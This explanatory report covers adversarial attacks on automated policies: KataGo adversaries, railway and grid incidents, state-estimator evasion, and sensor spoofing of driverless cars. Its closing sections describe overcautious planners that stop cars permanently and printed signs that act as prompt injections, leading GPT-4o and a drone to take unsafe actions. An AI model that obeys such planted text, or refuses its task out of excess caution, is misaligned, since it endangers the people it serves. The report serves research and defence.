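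Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with 0.13% as much computing power as was used to train KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. After the researchers gave KataGo a hand-written rule against ending games early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched version. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against the unpatched program at a superhuman setting. Training it took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Even amateurs could beat the adversary.

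Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against an updated version. After more training, the adversary won 47%, even with KataGo searching much more deeply.

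### What later defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

The KataGo team kept adding examples of the attack to the program's training, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary until it won 92% of games, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had used. A different adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

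Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender won 81% of games against it. To check whether the original network design was to blame, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

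The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defender looked further ahead. A stronger adversary, which had used about a quarter as much computing power as the defender, still won 42% at the highest look-ahead setting tested. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. But attackers could adapt, and the defenders did not generalise from one version of the ring attack to the next, although people find the versions about equally easy to handle.

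Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, suggests that searching ahead can make a program harder to exploit. The study used a card game called Legends of Code and Magic, whose champion program picks each move without searching ahead. An adversary trained against a frozen copy of the champion won about 90% of games. The same method won 62% and 69% of games against two versions of Rubin's own program, which searches ahead during play and is about as strong as the champion or slightly stronger. The 69% was against the version that considered more of the opponent's possible hidden cards. The adversary still won most games against both versions, and Rubin tried only one method of attack.

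### From a board game to a plant or a car

All these adversaries trained against a policy that did not change. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, this makes learning easier because a fixed opponent turns a game between several players into a stationary problem, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same odds of each result. Even a small neural network can then learn to exploit the opponent. When the opponent was better trained, the adversary still won an average of about 0.25 units a round, down from about 1.

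The Go adversaries also had advantages that a saboteur would seldom have. They could play as many games as their computers allowed, they learned the result of each one, and losing had no consequences for them. A frozen policy that an outsider can query without limit is therefore the worst case for the defender. High win rates under those conditions show that weaknesses exist and that training can find them, but not how quickly someone could find them in a working plant.

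At a power plant, each test takes time and may set off an alarm. A successful test causes a shutdown that engineers will investigate. The outsider may not see how the plant responded or know what else was happening inside it, and cannot reset it to try again. Settings also differ between plants, but many stay the same for years, so anything an outsider learns remains useful. Someone who obtains the same equipment, as the researchers did with the body scanner, can test it unobserved, but would still not know how a particular plant had configured it.

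A driverless car is easier to study because it operates in public. Anyone on the pavement can watch it respond to hundreds of pedestrians and cyclists without doing anything suspicious. But its cameras record people who repeatedly test it, and its developer can change the software for the whole fleet. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a system while the adversary is still learning, so that the adversary would no longer be studying a fixed policy. A robotaxi company could do this more easily than a plant operator, although both would have to check that the new policy was safe.

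### What explanations give away

Systems that explain their decisions can let people learn the policy with far fewer tests. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant with a score of 40 that a score of 52 would have been enough. The applicant now knows the cutoff, which would otherwise take up to seven tests to find. Researchers call this kind of statement a *counterfactual explanation* because it describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome.

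Another common type of explanation, a *gradient*, shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. In the simplest models, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The gradient is then the list of weights w₁, w₂ and so on, so a single explanation gives away nearly the whole rule.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which involved copying a model. In one of these, researchers copied a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, reaching 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only the network's answer. For larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. Another study used counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Reductions on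 this scale weaken any defence that relies on spotting unusually large numbers of queries.

Turning explanations off does not fully solve the problem. Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who worked out explanations from the system's ordinary answers, and others who used reports the system had produced for someone else. The danger also varies a great deal. In one study, explanations based on individual pixels did not help with copying image models, and the survey concludes that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe.

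Most of these experiments used images or tables of personal data, so they tell us only a limited amount about power grids. In the doctoral thesis *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), Sánchez Collado (2026) points out that false grid data must obey the laws of electricity and the rules of industrial communication to be believable. Sánchez Collado tested attacks on realistic grid equipment in a laboratory, including attacks on models that detect intruders or classify disturbances in the power supply. Explanations still reduced attackers' uncertainty and helped them mislead, corrupt or copy the models. Sánchez Collado calls explainability a "double-edged sword", since the auditors and contractors who need explanations could also leak them.

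An explanation can also point an attacker to the wrong inputs. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury, Li and Wang, 2026) compares two ways of ranking the inputs to models that estimate how much power each generator should produce. A standard explanation method ranked them by their influence on the result. The other ranking was by vulnerability, meaning how far a false value could change the result before a detector flagged it. The top tenth of the two rankings overlapped by only 20% to 60% on the smallest of three test grids, depending on the detector, and by 20% to 25% on the largest. Influential inputs are often closely tied to other measurements, which makes a false value easier to detect.

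When Chowdhury and colleagues also accounted for how easily a detector would flag a change, the overlap rose to between 70% and 89% across the three grids. They used synthetic data and changed one input at a time, so a coordinated attack might produce a different ranking. Their result suggests that an explanation alone is a poor guide for an attacker. It is weaker evidence that releasing an explanation is safe, because their method did not require knowing which detector the operator used, and an attacker with similar data might also be able to estimate which changes would be flagged.

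### How secrecy fails

Secrecy can usefully delay an attacker, especially if the operator uses the time to change the policy. After KataGo's developers updated its training, the adversary needed further training, which took about half the computing power of its original training, and then won 47% of games instead of 97%. Each change forces the attacker to do more work, although usually less than the first attack required. Changes also create work for the operator of a plant or grid, because engineers have to test new settings and neighbouring equipment may rely on the old ones.

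The protection can also disappear with little warning. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. One of them, an expert Go player, then studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and other people later beat several leading programs the same way. Years without an attack may mean that an operator's policy is hard to learn, or only that nobody has seriously tried to learn it.

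When secrecy fails, it fails for every copy of the system at once, so attacking shared software takes less work per target. Suppose finding a reliable trigger takes 1,000 hours. An attacker must spend that long on each plant if every plant has its own policy, but an average of only one hour per car if 1,000 cars run the same software. The fleet's owner may, however, be able to repair all the cars with one update.

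Using different software gives only partial protection. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But people who understood why the attack worked on KataGo could still beat these programs. The human expert beat Leela Zero, and other players beat ELF OpenGo.

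## Have attackers triggered the automatic responses of industrial systems?

Yes, and the clearest case is from August 2023, when people with no access to the Polish railway's computers stopped trains by broadcasting a false emergency signal. In most of the better-known attacks on power grids and industrial plants, intruders instead broke into a control network and gave the orders themselves, so they had much less need to predict how the system would respond.

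*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) distinguishes direct manipulation from indirect attacks. In an indirect attack, the intruder falsifies the data seen by the controller or its operators, whose normal response then causes the damage.

### Trains stopped by a false signal

Polish trains carry a radio receiver that applies the brakes when it picks up an emergency signal called radio-stop. Railway staff who see a danger can send the signal to stop the trains within range. The signal is not authenticated, so the receiver cannot check who sent it.

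On the night of 25 to 26 August 2023, false signals delayed more than 20 services in the north-western region of West Pomerania (Notes from Poland, 2023). Officials said nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed in at least four regions over the weekend, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). That Sunday, police in the eastern city of Białystok arrested two men, and Reuters (2023) reported that one was a serving police officer.

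After the arrests, more signals stopped another 25 passenger trains in four regions on Tuesday 29 August, with an average delay of seven minutes, according to the rail operator's spokesman in TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Prosecutors charged the two men, who faced up to eight years in prison, but the later stops suggest that other people were sending the signal too.

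Poland's railway regulator had already been recording about 500 cases a year of this kind of misuse, which it classed as hooliganism, along with throwing stones at trains. The head of the rail operator, PKP PLK, said in a statement carried by Radio Kraków that such cases were relatively frequent and caused delays of between tens of seconds and somewhat over ten minutes. He said the railway needed the system because it had prevented many dangerous events.

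The figures support him. The stops on 29 August delayed 25 trains by a total of about three hours, and a railway should accept many such days before it gives up a signal that prevents collisions.

PKP PLK also maintained that false signals did not affect safety. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) considered a later case more serious. In April 2025, it announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, and said he had created a risk of a large-scale disaster (ABW, 2025). Each organisation had an interest in describing the danger as it did, but their claims are largely compatible, since braking is the safest thing a train can do in most places, though perhaps not on a bridge.

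The repair has been slow. In 2023 PKP PLK promised to speed up the replacement of analogue radios with digital ones, at a cost of about 200 million zloty, much of it to be paid by the train companies. In January 2025 the infrastructure ministry told parliament that the operator had started replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to begin studying a signal that would be harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Digital radio, which would let the operator encode the signal, then covered about 1,600 km of line. The schedule for equipping about 13,800 km was in mediation with the contractor, and the ministry could not say when the work would be finished.

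This trigger is hard to replace partly because so many parties share it. A train with only a new receiver would miss a genuine alarm from an old transmitter. The old signal therefore has to keep working until everyone has changed over, and until then anyone who can imitate it can still stop a train.

### A brake link with the same weakness

American freight trains have a similar problem, although nobody is known to have exploited it. A device on the last car exchanges radio messages with another in the locomotive, and the driver can use this link to apply the brakes from the rear. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) that the link's authentication is weak. An attacker could therefore send brake commands, which CISA says could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

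The second possibility, failed brakes, is worse than anything PKP PLK described. A false radio-stop signal makes a train stop at the wrong time, but brake failure leaves it unable to stop when it needs to.

CISA gave the weakness a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and confirmed that it affects every version of the protocol, including equipment from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. CISA had received no reports of public exploitation, and attackers could not exploit the weakness over the internet. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. If so, the absence of known attacks over that time is mildly reassuring, but it also helps explain why the railways did not hurry to replace the equipment.

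Siemens says it currently has no software fix planned, because the weakness is in the shared protocol and not in its own product. The Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, is pursuing new equipment to replace it. In the meantime, CISA recommends general measures such as firewalls and secure remote access. These are sensible for a control network, but they do little against a forged radio message, because the message doesn't pass through that network.

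### When the safety system is the target

In 2017, attackers reached the controllers of the safety instrumented system at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install malware that researchers later named Triton. According to Cary and Cebul, an error in the malware forced the safety system into its fail-safe state, and the plant shut down. Without that error, they argue, the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges over the attack against an employee of a research institute linked to Russia's defence ministry. The prosecutors counted two emergency shutdowns at the plant.

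In this case the predictable response worked against the attackers, because it kept the plant safe and alerted its owner that something was wrong. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, then began working on a software fix and a tool for finding the malware. Cary and Cebul put the number of other sites using the same device at 18,000, although attackers would have to modify the malware for each new target.

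The shutdown was still a loss to the plant's owner, and it would have satisfied an adversary who only wanted to stop the plant. In 2014, Havex, a program that gathers information about industrial networks, reportedly also triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant by accident. Two accidents are limited evidence, but they suggest that intruders can cause a shutdown long before they understand a plant well enough to damage it. Cary and Cebul note that some past attackers spent up to seven months inside a target's network before acting.

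Attackers also targeted protective equipment on Ukraine's grid. In December 2016, malware called CRASHOVERRIDE caused a short blackout in Kyiv. It searched the grid company's network for equipment and sent commands to what it found, so the attack depended on breaking into the network. Operators restored power by switching equipment manually. Cary and Cebul attribute the attack to a unit of Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 the US Justice Department charged six of that service's officers over this and other attacks.

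The malware also tried and failed to disrupt the grid's protective features. Joe Slowik, then at the security firm Dragos, argued in 2019 that this was the more serious part of the plan. He thought the attackers wanted the protective relays disabled when operators hurried to restore power, so that restoring it could damage equipment. If he is right, the attackers did rely on a predictable response, but from the operators rather than the machinery. Because the attempt failed, his evidence is the malware's design rather than any effect on the grid.

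In both of these cases, the attackers tried to disable the fail-safe response because it would have prevented the damage they wanted to cause. Deliberately triggering that response makes sense only for an attacker whose aim is disruption.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and low temperatures, intruders caused both disruption and destruction in Poland by attacking wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, the national response team, describes most of the attacks. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which the team published in August, adds the attack on the smaller heat and power plant.

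| Site | What the intruders did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Damaged equipment linking the farms to grid operators | Operators lost contact, but the farms kept generating |
| Large plant heating nearly half a million customers | Tried to erase data across its network | Security software halted the erasure on more than 100 machines |
| Smaller plant heating about 50,000 residents | Stopped its controllers and locked staff out of them | A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down briefly, but customers kept their heat and power |

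The intruders relied almost entirely on breaking in. Many of the devices at the farms still had their default passwords, and the intruders could log in remotely without a second form of identification. At the smaller plant, they explored the network for about a week and then ordered the controllers to stop, so they did not have to know what conditions would make the turbine shut itself down.

The automatic responses mattered more in limiting the damage, because the farms kept generating when they lost contact with the grid operators. If their policy had been to disconnect, the same attack would have taken 30 farms off the grid. CERT Polska calculated that even this would not have destabilised the Polish system at the time, but it could matter in a country with more such farms or on a day with less spare power. The intruders had enough access to interrupt generation directly, so the policy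 alone did not guarantee that the farms would keep running. In two cases they also disabled protective relays, which removes protection but does not necessarily stop generation.

At the large plant, the defenders' own security software watched decoy files and raised an alarm as soon as something began to alter them. It stopped the intruders' program, and when they tried a slightly modified version the same day, it stopped that too. An automatic response that its owner can fully predict can therefore still surprise an attacker who doesn't know what triggers it.

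The smaller plant's staff did not realise they had been attacked. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. Staff had quickly restored the controllers from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. Plants often stop for innocent reasons, so the public record probably omits some shutdowns that attackers caused.

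Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of Static Tundra, a group The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the activity with moderate confidence to a different group.

The measures CERT Polska recommends all concern access. It advises operators to restrict contact between devices on a shared mobile network, to trust such a network no more than the internet, to replace default passwords and to monitor the traffic. None of these measures changes how a turbine or a wind farm responds, and none would have helped the railway.

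### Fooling the grid's consistency check

A more sophisticated attack would leave the equipment running and falsify what operators see of it. Control rooms receive more measurements than they need, so they can check them against one another. Suppose meters show 60 and 40 units of power entering a junction on two lines, and a third line carries power out. Ignoring losses, the third meter should read 100. If it reads 130, at least one meter is wrong, and readings from neighbouring parts of the grid help to show which.

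Operators check the readings from the whole network at once, using a program called a state estimator. Given a model of how the lines connect, the program finds the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings. It then compares each reading with the value expected from that fit, and flags bad data if the mismatch is larger than ordinary meter error would explain.

In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter proved that an adversary who knows the grid model and controls enough meters can evade this check by falsifying the readings so that they still agree with one another. The false readings then describe a possible but incorrect state of the grid, and the mismatch is exactly what it would have been without the attack. Such a falsification always exists if the adversary controls more meters than the grid has spare measurements. Otherwise, it depends on which meters the adversary controls.

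The check tests only whether readings are consistent with each other. It works well against broken meters because faults in separate meters rarely agree, but an attacker who knows the rule can falsify several readings consistently so that they pass.

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on a simulated 14-node network in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. The attack changed the mismatch by about one part in a hundred trillion, which is no more than a computer's rounding error.

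It is less clear whether anyone could do this to a working grid. The attacker has to alter several meters or their messages together, which normally means breaking in first. They also need an accurate, current model of the network. Hoque and colleagues say that full knowledge is the strongest assumption an analyst can make about the attacker, and that it is difficult to satisfy in practice. Grids change as operators switch lines in and out, and some researchers propose deliberately changing settings to make an attacker's model outdated.

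The 2009 proof also uses a linear model of power flow, whereas real state estimators use the full nonlinear equations. Hoque and colleagues point out that an attack designed for the linear model will not, in general, escape a check based on the full equations. But they also show that an adversary who knows the full model can defeat that check in the same way. The attacker therefore needs more knowledge, but the check still doesn't provide the guarantee it was supposed to give.

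A false estimate of the grid's state also does harm only if someone relies on it. Operators might reroute power away from a line that isn't overloaded, or fail to relieve one that is. None of the attacks on the Polish and Ukrainian grids described above depended on deceiving a state estimator. Intruders who can already command equipment can cause an outage more easily by using that control directly.

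Recent work on detection looks for evidence that the consistency check ignores. Hoque and colleagues tested a detector on real traffic from grid equipment. It caught between 87% and 98% of attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside otherwise normal messages. The detector examined only the outside of each message, where the values do not appear, so a better algorithm using the same information could not have found the changed values.

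They also compared two tests that monitor the estimated state of the grid. One forecasts the next state and raises an alarm if the estimate differs too much from the forecast. It misses falsifications that grow slowly, because the forecast adapts to them. The other learns which combinations of conditions occur in normal operation and flags unusual ones, even if they develop slowly. On a simulated network of 118 nodes, the second test caught every attack until the changes became very gradual. At an even slower rate, it caught 48% of attacks, compared with 14% for the forecasting test.

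Both tests aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would be a burden in a control room that may go years without an attack. The second test can also miss some attacks, since other researchers have shown that falsified data resembling normal operation can get past detectors of this type. Each new check limits what an attacker can do, but the attacker can also learn the policy that check follows.

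### Attacks through many household appliances

An adversary could also change the demand that meters measure without tampering with the meters. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who had taken control of many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switched them on at the same time. The attacker has to break into the appliances but not into the grid. With respect to the grid, this is staging, because the extra demand is real and the meters report it correctly.

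The grid's own protection then causes the damage. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of the load. Soltan and colleagues estimated that raising demand by that much would take about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households.

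Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied the following year in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and represented its protective systems in more detail. One of these, automatic load shedding, disconnects some customers when demand exceeds supply, to keep the rest of the grid running. In the simulations, appliance attacks could split the grid into separate parts and trigger load shedding, but the grid withstood a wide variety of attacks without a general blackout.

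The original study and the reply used different grids, starting conditions and models of protection, so the reply does not show that the original was wrong about Poland in 2008. It does make the 1% figure a poor guide to grids in general. The reply's detailed model of protection is a good reason to give it more weight, because the original result depends on what happens after the first lines disconnect.

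Even if the more comforting result holds, an attacker could exploit load shedding, which protects the grid by deliberately cutting power to some customers. An attacker who could not black out a whole country might still cut off part of a city. Both papers also assume the attacker already controls the appliances, and neither measures how hard it would be to gain that control.

### A blackout without an attacker

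The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows how far automatic disconnections can spread in a real grid. The Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack, and an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage.

Voltages on the Spanish grid had been unstable that morning. Shortly after 12:32, power plants in the south began to disconnect, removing about 2,200 megawatts of generation within 20 seconds, according to an early ENTSO-E estimate. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss raised it further, and more plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Load shedding started automatically as the grid's frequency fell, but it could not stop the collapse. Within about half a minute of the first large losses, most of the Iberian peninsula had no power.

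Disconnecting made sense for each plant, since excessive voltage can destroy equipment, but one plant's disconnection helped to trigger the next. Load shedding may even have made matters worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage. The government's inquiry also found that some plants had disconnected too early, before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed it.

In a simple model, ten plants disconnect to protect themselves against high voltage, and each disconnection raises the voltage by one step. If their thresholds are all the same, or one step apart, the first disconnection leads to the loss of all ten. If the thresholds are two steps apart, only the first plant disconnects. But the plants with the highest thresholds must be able to tolerate the highest voltages, so an operator choosing these settings has to weigh wear and risk at individual plants against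 the survival of the grid.

The blackout is only indirect evidence about attacks. It shows that a cascade of correct and nearly correct responses can bring down a national grid. But the grid was already in an unusual condition, which an adversary would have to create or wait for. In December 2025, attackers gained access to 30 sites in Poland, but even with that access they could not have destabilised the country's power system, according to CERT Polska's analysis.

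### Evidence about AI controllers

Fixed rules, direct commands or people stopped the trains, turbines and plants in these cases. No AI system is known to have made any of those decisions. AI appears only on the attackers' side. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written much of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The program's method for overwriting files seemed intended to save time but was slower than the obvious alternative.

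Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones. Attackers could use a model trained on a plant's stored data to rehearse an attack and avoid errors like the one that exposed Triton. They could also use it to generate convincing false readings, or false alarms that lead operators to ignore real ones. Cary and Cebul based these 2020 forecasts on laboratory research and past malware, and none of the incidents above confirms them.

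They also observed that almost every industrial site is configured differently, which makes an attack hard to repeat elsewhere. Radio-stop lacked this protection because the same signal worked on trains across the country. AI controllers would lack it too if many plants ran the same model.

The closest evidence about learned policies in the grid comes from the detectors. Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.96 out of 1 on shuffled data and 0.88 on data recorded later than its training data. Two attacks that adapted to the detector lowered its score to 0.67 and 0.34. Those attacks altered the detector's inputs in ways that a real grid would not allow, so the figures overstate the danger. But an attack that was consistent with the grid's physics exposed the same kind of weakness in a separate simulation.

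A learned rule would not have helped the railways, because a controller that must obey an emergency signal will also obey a forged one if it cannot distinguish the two. An AI controller could also make attacks harder to recognise. Staff at the smaller Polish plant mistook sabotage for a contractor's error even though their controllers followed rules that engineers could read. If they had used a learned controller that sometimes shut down for reasons nobody could reconstruct, they might also have mistaken the sabotage for one of those shutdowns.

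## What has spoofing of autonomous vehicles shown?

One forged radio signal could stop a Polish train because the receiver did not check who sent it. A driverless car is harder to trigger because it combines and interprets readings from several sensors before it brakes or steers. But researchers have fooled every main type of sensor these cars use, and in simulation they have stopped cars without fooling any sensor. There is much less evidence that such attacks work on vehicles that people can buy or hail.

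### From a false signal to the brakes

A driverless car's software usually works in stages. The raw data comes from cameras, satellite receivers and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Perception software identifies nearby objects, and localisation software estimates where the car is. A tracker follows each object over time, and a prediction stage estimates where it will go next. A planner then decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes, and a controller operates the brakes and steering.

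A false signal affects the car's movement only if it passes every stage and reaches the planner as a situation with a known response. If a false object must pass four stages, with an independent 80% chance of passing each, it reaches the brakes only 41% of the time. Testing only the first stage would give a success rate of 80%.

In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced this chain through 121 papers on attacks and defences. Many attacks fail because the error they cause is too brief, too imprecise or too far from the car. A tracker may discard an object that appears in only one camera frame, and a planner does not need to brake hard for a distant object.

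Later stages can also make an error worse. If a nonexistent vehicle some way ahead seems to be heading into the car's path, the prediction stage may forecast an imminent collision. Zhang and colleagues used recorded driving data to show that a small error in a car's estimate of its own position could make another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards the car.

The result also depends on details that differ between systems. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses its neural network for prediction only in some situations and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack relied on a false prediction about a parked car, and Apollo would not have made that prediction.

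### Cameras, lidar and satellite navigation

Zhang and colleagues found published attacks on all the main sensors, with different limits on each.

| Sensor | Errors that researchers have caused | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Missed, misread or imaginary objects; wrong lane or position | The view changes with light, distance and movement |
| Lidar | Hidden or imaginary objects; delays; wrong position | Nearby objects are hard to fake, and newer hardware resists forged pulses |
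| Radar | Hidden, imaginary or displaced objects | Forged signals weaken with distance |
| Satellite navigation | Wrong position, which can take a vehicle off the road | Forged positions are imprecise, and other sensors help to correct them |

Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine sensors, which is a basic protection. If an attack hides an object from the lidar, the camera may still detect it. Combining sensors does not guarantee safety, because some attacks fool two sensors together and others fool the one the software relies on most. Even so, a success rate measured on one sensor is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a car that uses several.

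The evidence is thinnest for attacks on the later stages. Most attacks on tracking assume the car detects objects by camera alone. Attacks on prediction have mainly succeeded in isolated frames, and one study found it much harder to sustain the error for six frames in a row.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary reflective surfaces to make a lidar register objects that were not there or miss real ones. The attack needed no transmitter because the surfaces reflected the car's own laser pulses. On a research vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system, the false objects led to emergency braking. A false lidar reading can therefore make a real vehicle brake, although a commercial robotaxi has different software and usually more sensors to compare.

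### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Many newer cars read traffic signs with a camera, and the best evidence about spoofing cars on sale comes from altering those signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work more widely. They took three published methods of altering a sign so that a camera fails to detect it, and tried them on four car models from brands that sell well in the United States. Outsiders cannot normally inspect a commercial car's software, so the researchers designed the alterations using public software, then checked whether they also worked on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public software.

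Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar software. One of the three methods had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four models here.

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model. One method that fooled the car had worked on unfamiliar software only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so a laboratory figure can also understate the danger to a particular car. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer. They ran each combination only three times, so they could have missed attacks that work occasionally, and they tested only at low speed and in daylight.

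Part of the explanation may be that three of the four car models kept a detected sign in memory until they passed its position, even if the testers had taken the sign away a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent the camera from ever detecting it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once.

If a camera has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an alteration with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign each time will hide it all ten times only 35% of the time, while a false sign with a 10% chance of being detected each time will be detected at least once 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

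The memory makes the car less likely to miss a real stop sign but more likely to accept a false one. This should help an attacker who wants the car to stop needlessly, though Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars.

### Planners that are too cautious

An adversary may be able to stop a car without fooling its sensors. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless situations that a working planner treats so cautiously that it abandons its task. They called this kind of attack *semantic denial of service*. It is a form of staging, because the objects are real and the car perceives them correctly.

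The researchers tested three planners, two from different versions of Apollo and one from Autoware. They first wrote down conditions under which a careful driver would carry on. For example, a car should keep following an empty lane if everything nearby stays outside it. Their program then added ordinary objects, pedestrians and vehicles to simulated scenes within those conditions, and checked whether the planner still carried on. The program monitored the planner's code as it ran to measure how close each scene came to changing the decision, and used that measurement to choose the next scene.

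The program found nine vulnerabilities. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, and seven of those could cause a permanent stop. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation with the complete driving system, the car was still stopped on a clear road after about half an hour.

Wan and colleagues traced most of the vulnerabilities to overcautious rules, such as safety margins that were too wide, and one to a programming error. A developer can fix the error without making the car less careful, but narrowing a safety margin is a harder decision because the margin also protects people when someone steps into the road or a sensor measures a distance incorrectly.

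The testers had access to the planners' code, which an outsider attacking a commercial fleet would not normally have. With that access, and starting from suitable scenes, their program took an average of 46 seconds to find each vulnerability, while a general-purpose testing program that used none of their methods found nothing in 24 hours. Developers have the same access to their own code, so this kind of search should help defenders more than attackers, as long as developers run it first.

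Wan and colleagues demonstrated the attacks in simulation and with sensor recordings from a real vehicle. They did not test any commercial fleet, but they described a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block the road. Waymo's remote staff tried to help twice and made things worse. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspected the planner, but there was no official explanation.

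All three planners followed programmed rules, but some newer driving models learn to plan and also put their reasoning into words. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes two ways to test such a model by corrupting its text input but not its camera images. The first tries many corruptions to find the most harmful, which indicates how bad the worst case could be. The second applies one random corruption at each decision, which is closer to what might happen on the road. Either way, a real attacker would first need a way to change the text.

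### Machines that read signs

If a system runs on a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input and answers in text, any text within the camera's view can give an attacker a way to influence the system. The model can read a sign correctly but mistake it for an instruction from the model's operator.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed printed signs in front of a small robot car while another vehicle blocked its path. They gave photographs from the car's camera to two models and asked what the car should do. With a sign on the blocking vehicle, OpenAI's GPT-4o's answer was to proceed about 88% of the time, compared with 4% without a sign. The figures for InternVL, an open model, were 54% and 17%. In one case, GPT-4o's answer mentioned the risk of a collision but treated the sign as an indication that it was safe to proceed.

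Unlike the planner attacks, which exploited caution, these signs overcame the model's caution. A sign also led a drone to choose an unsafe roof in 92% of simulated emergency landings, while without the sign it always chose the safe roof. Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models that are now well out of date, and they did not test any commercial vehicle.

Ignoring all text would stop these attacks, but the car would then miss a sign held up by a road worker. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an irrelevant advertisement in one scene and drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign in another. Making the model rely more or less on text in general would correct one of these errors at the risk of worsening the other. The paper proposes judging whether the text is relevant and fits the rest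 of the scene, which let the system ignore the advertisement.

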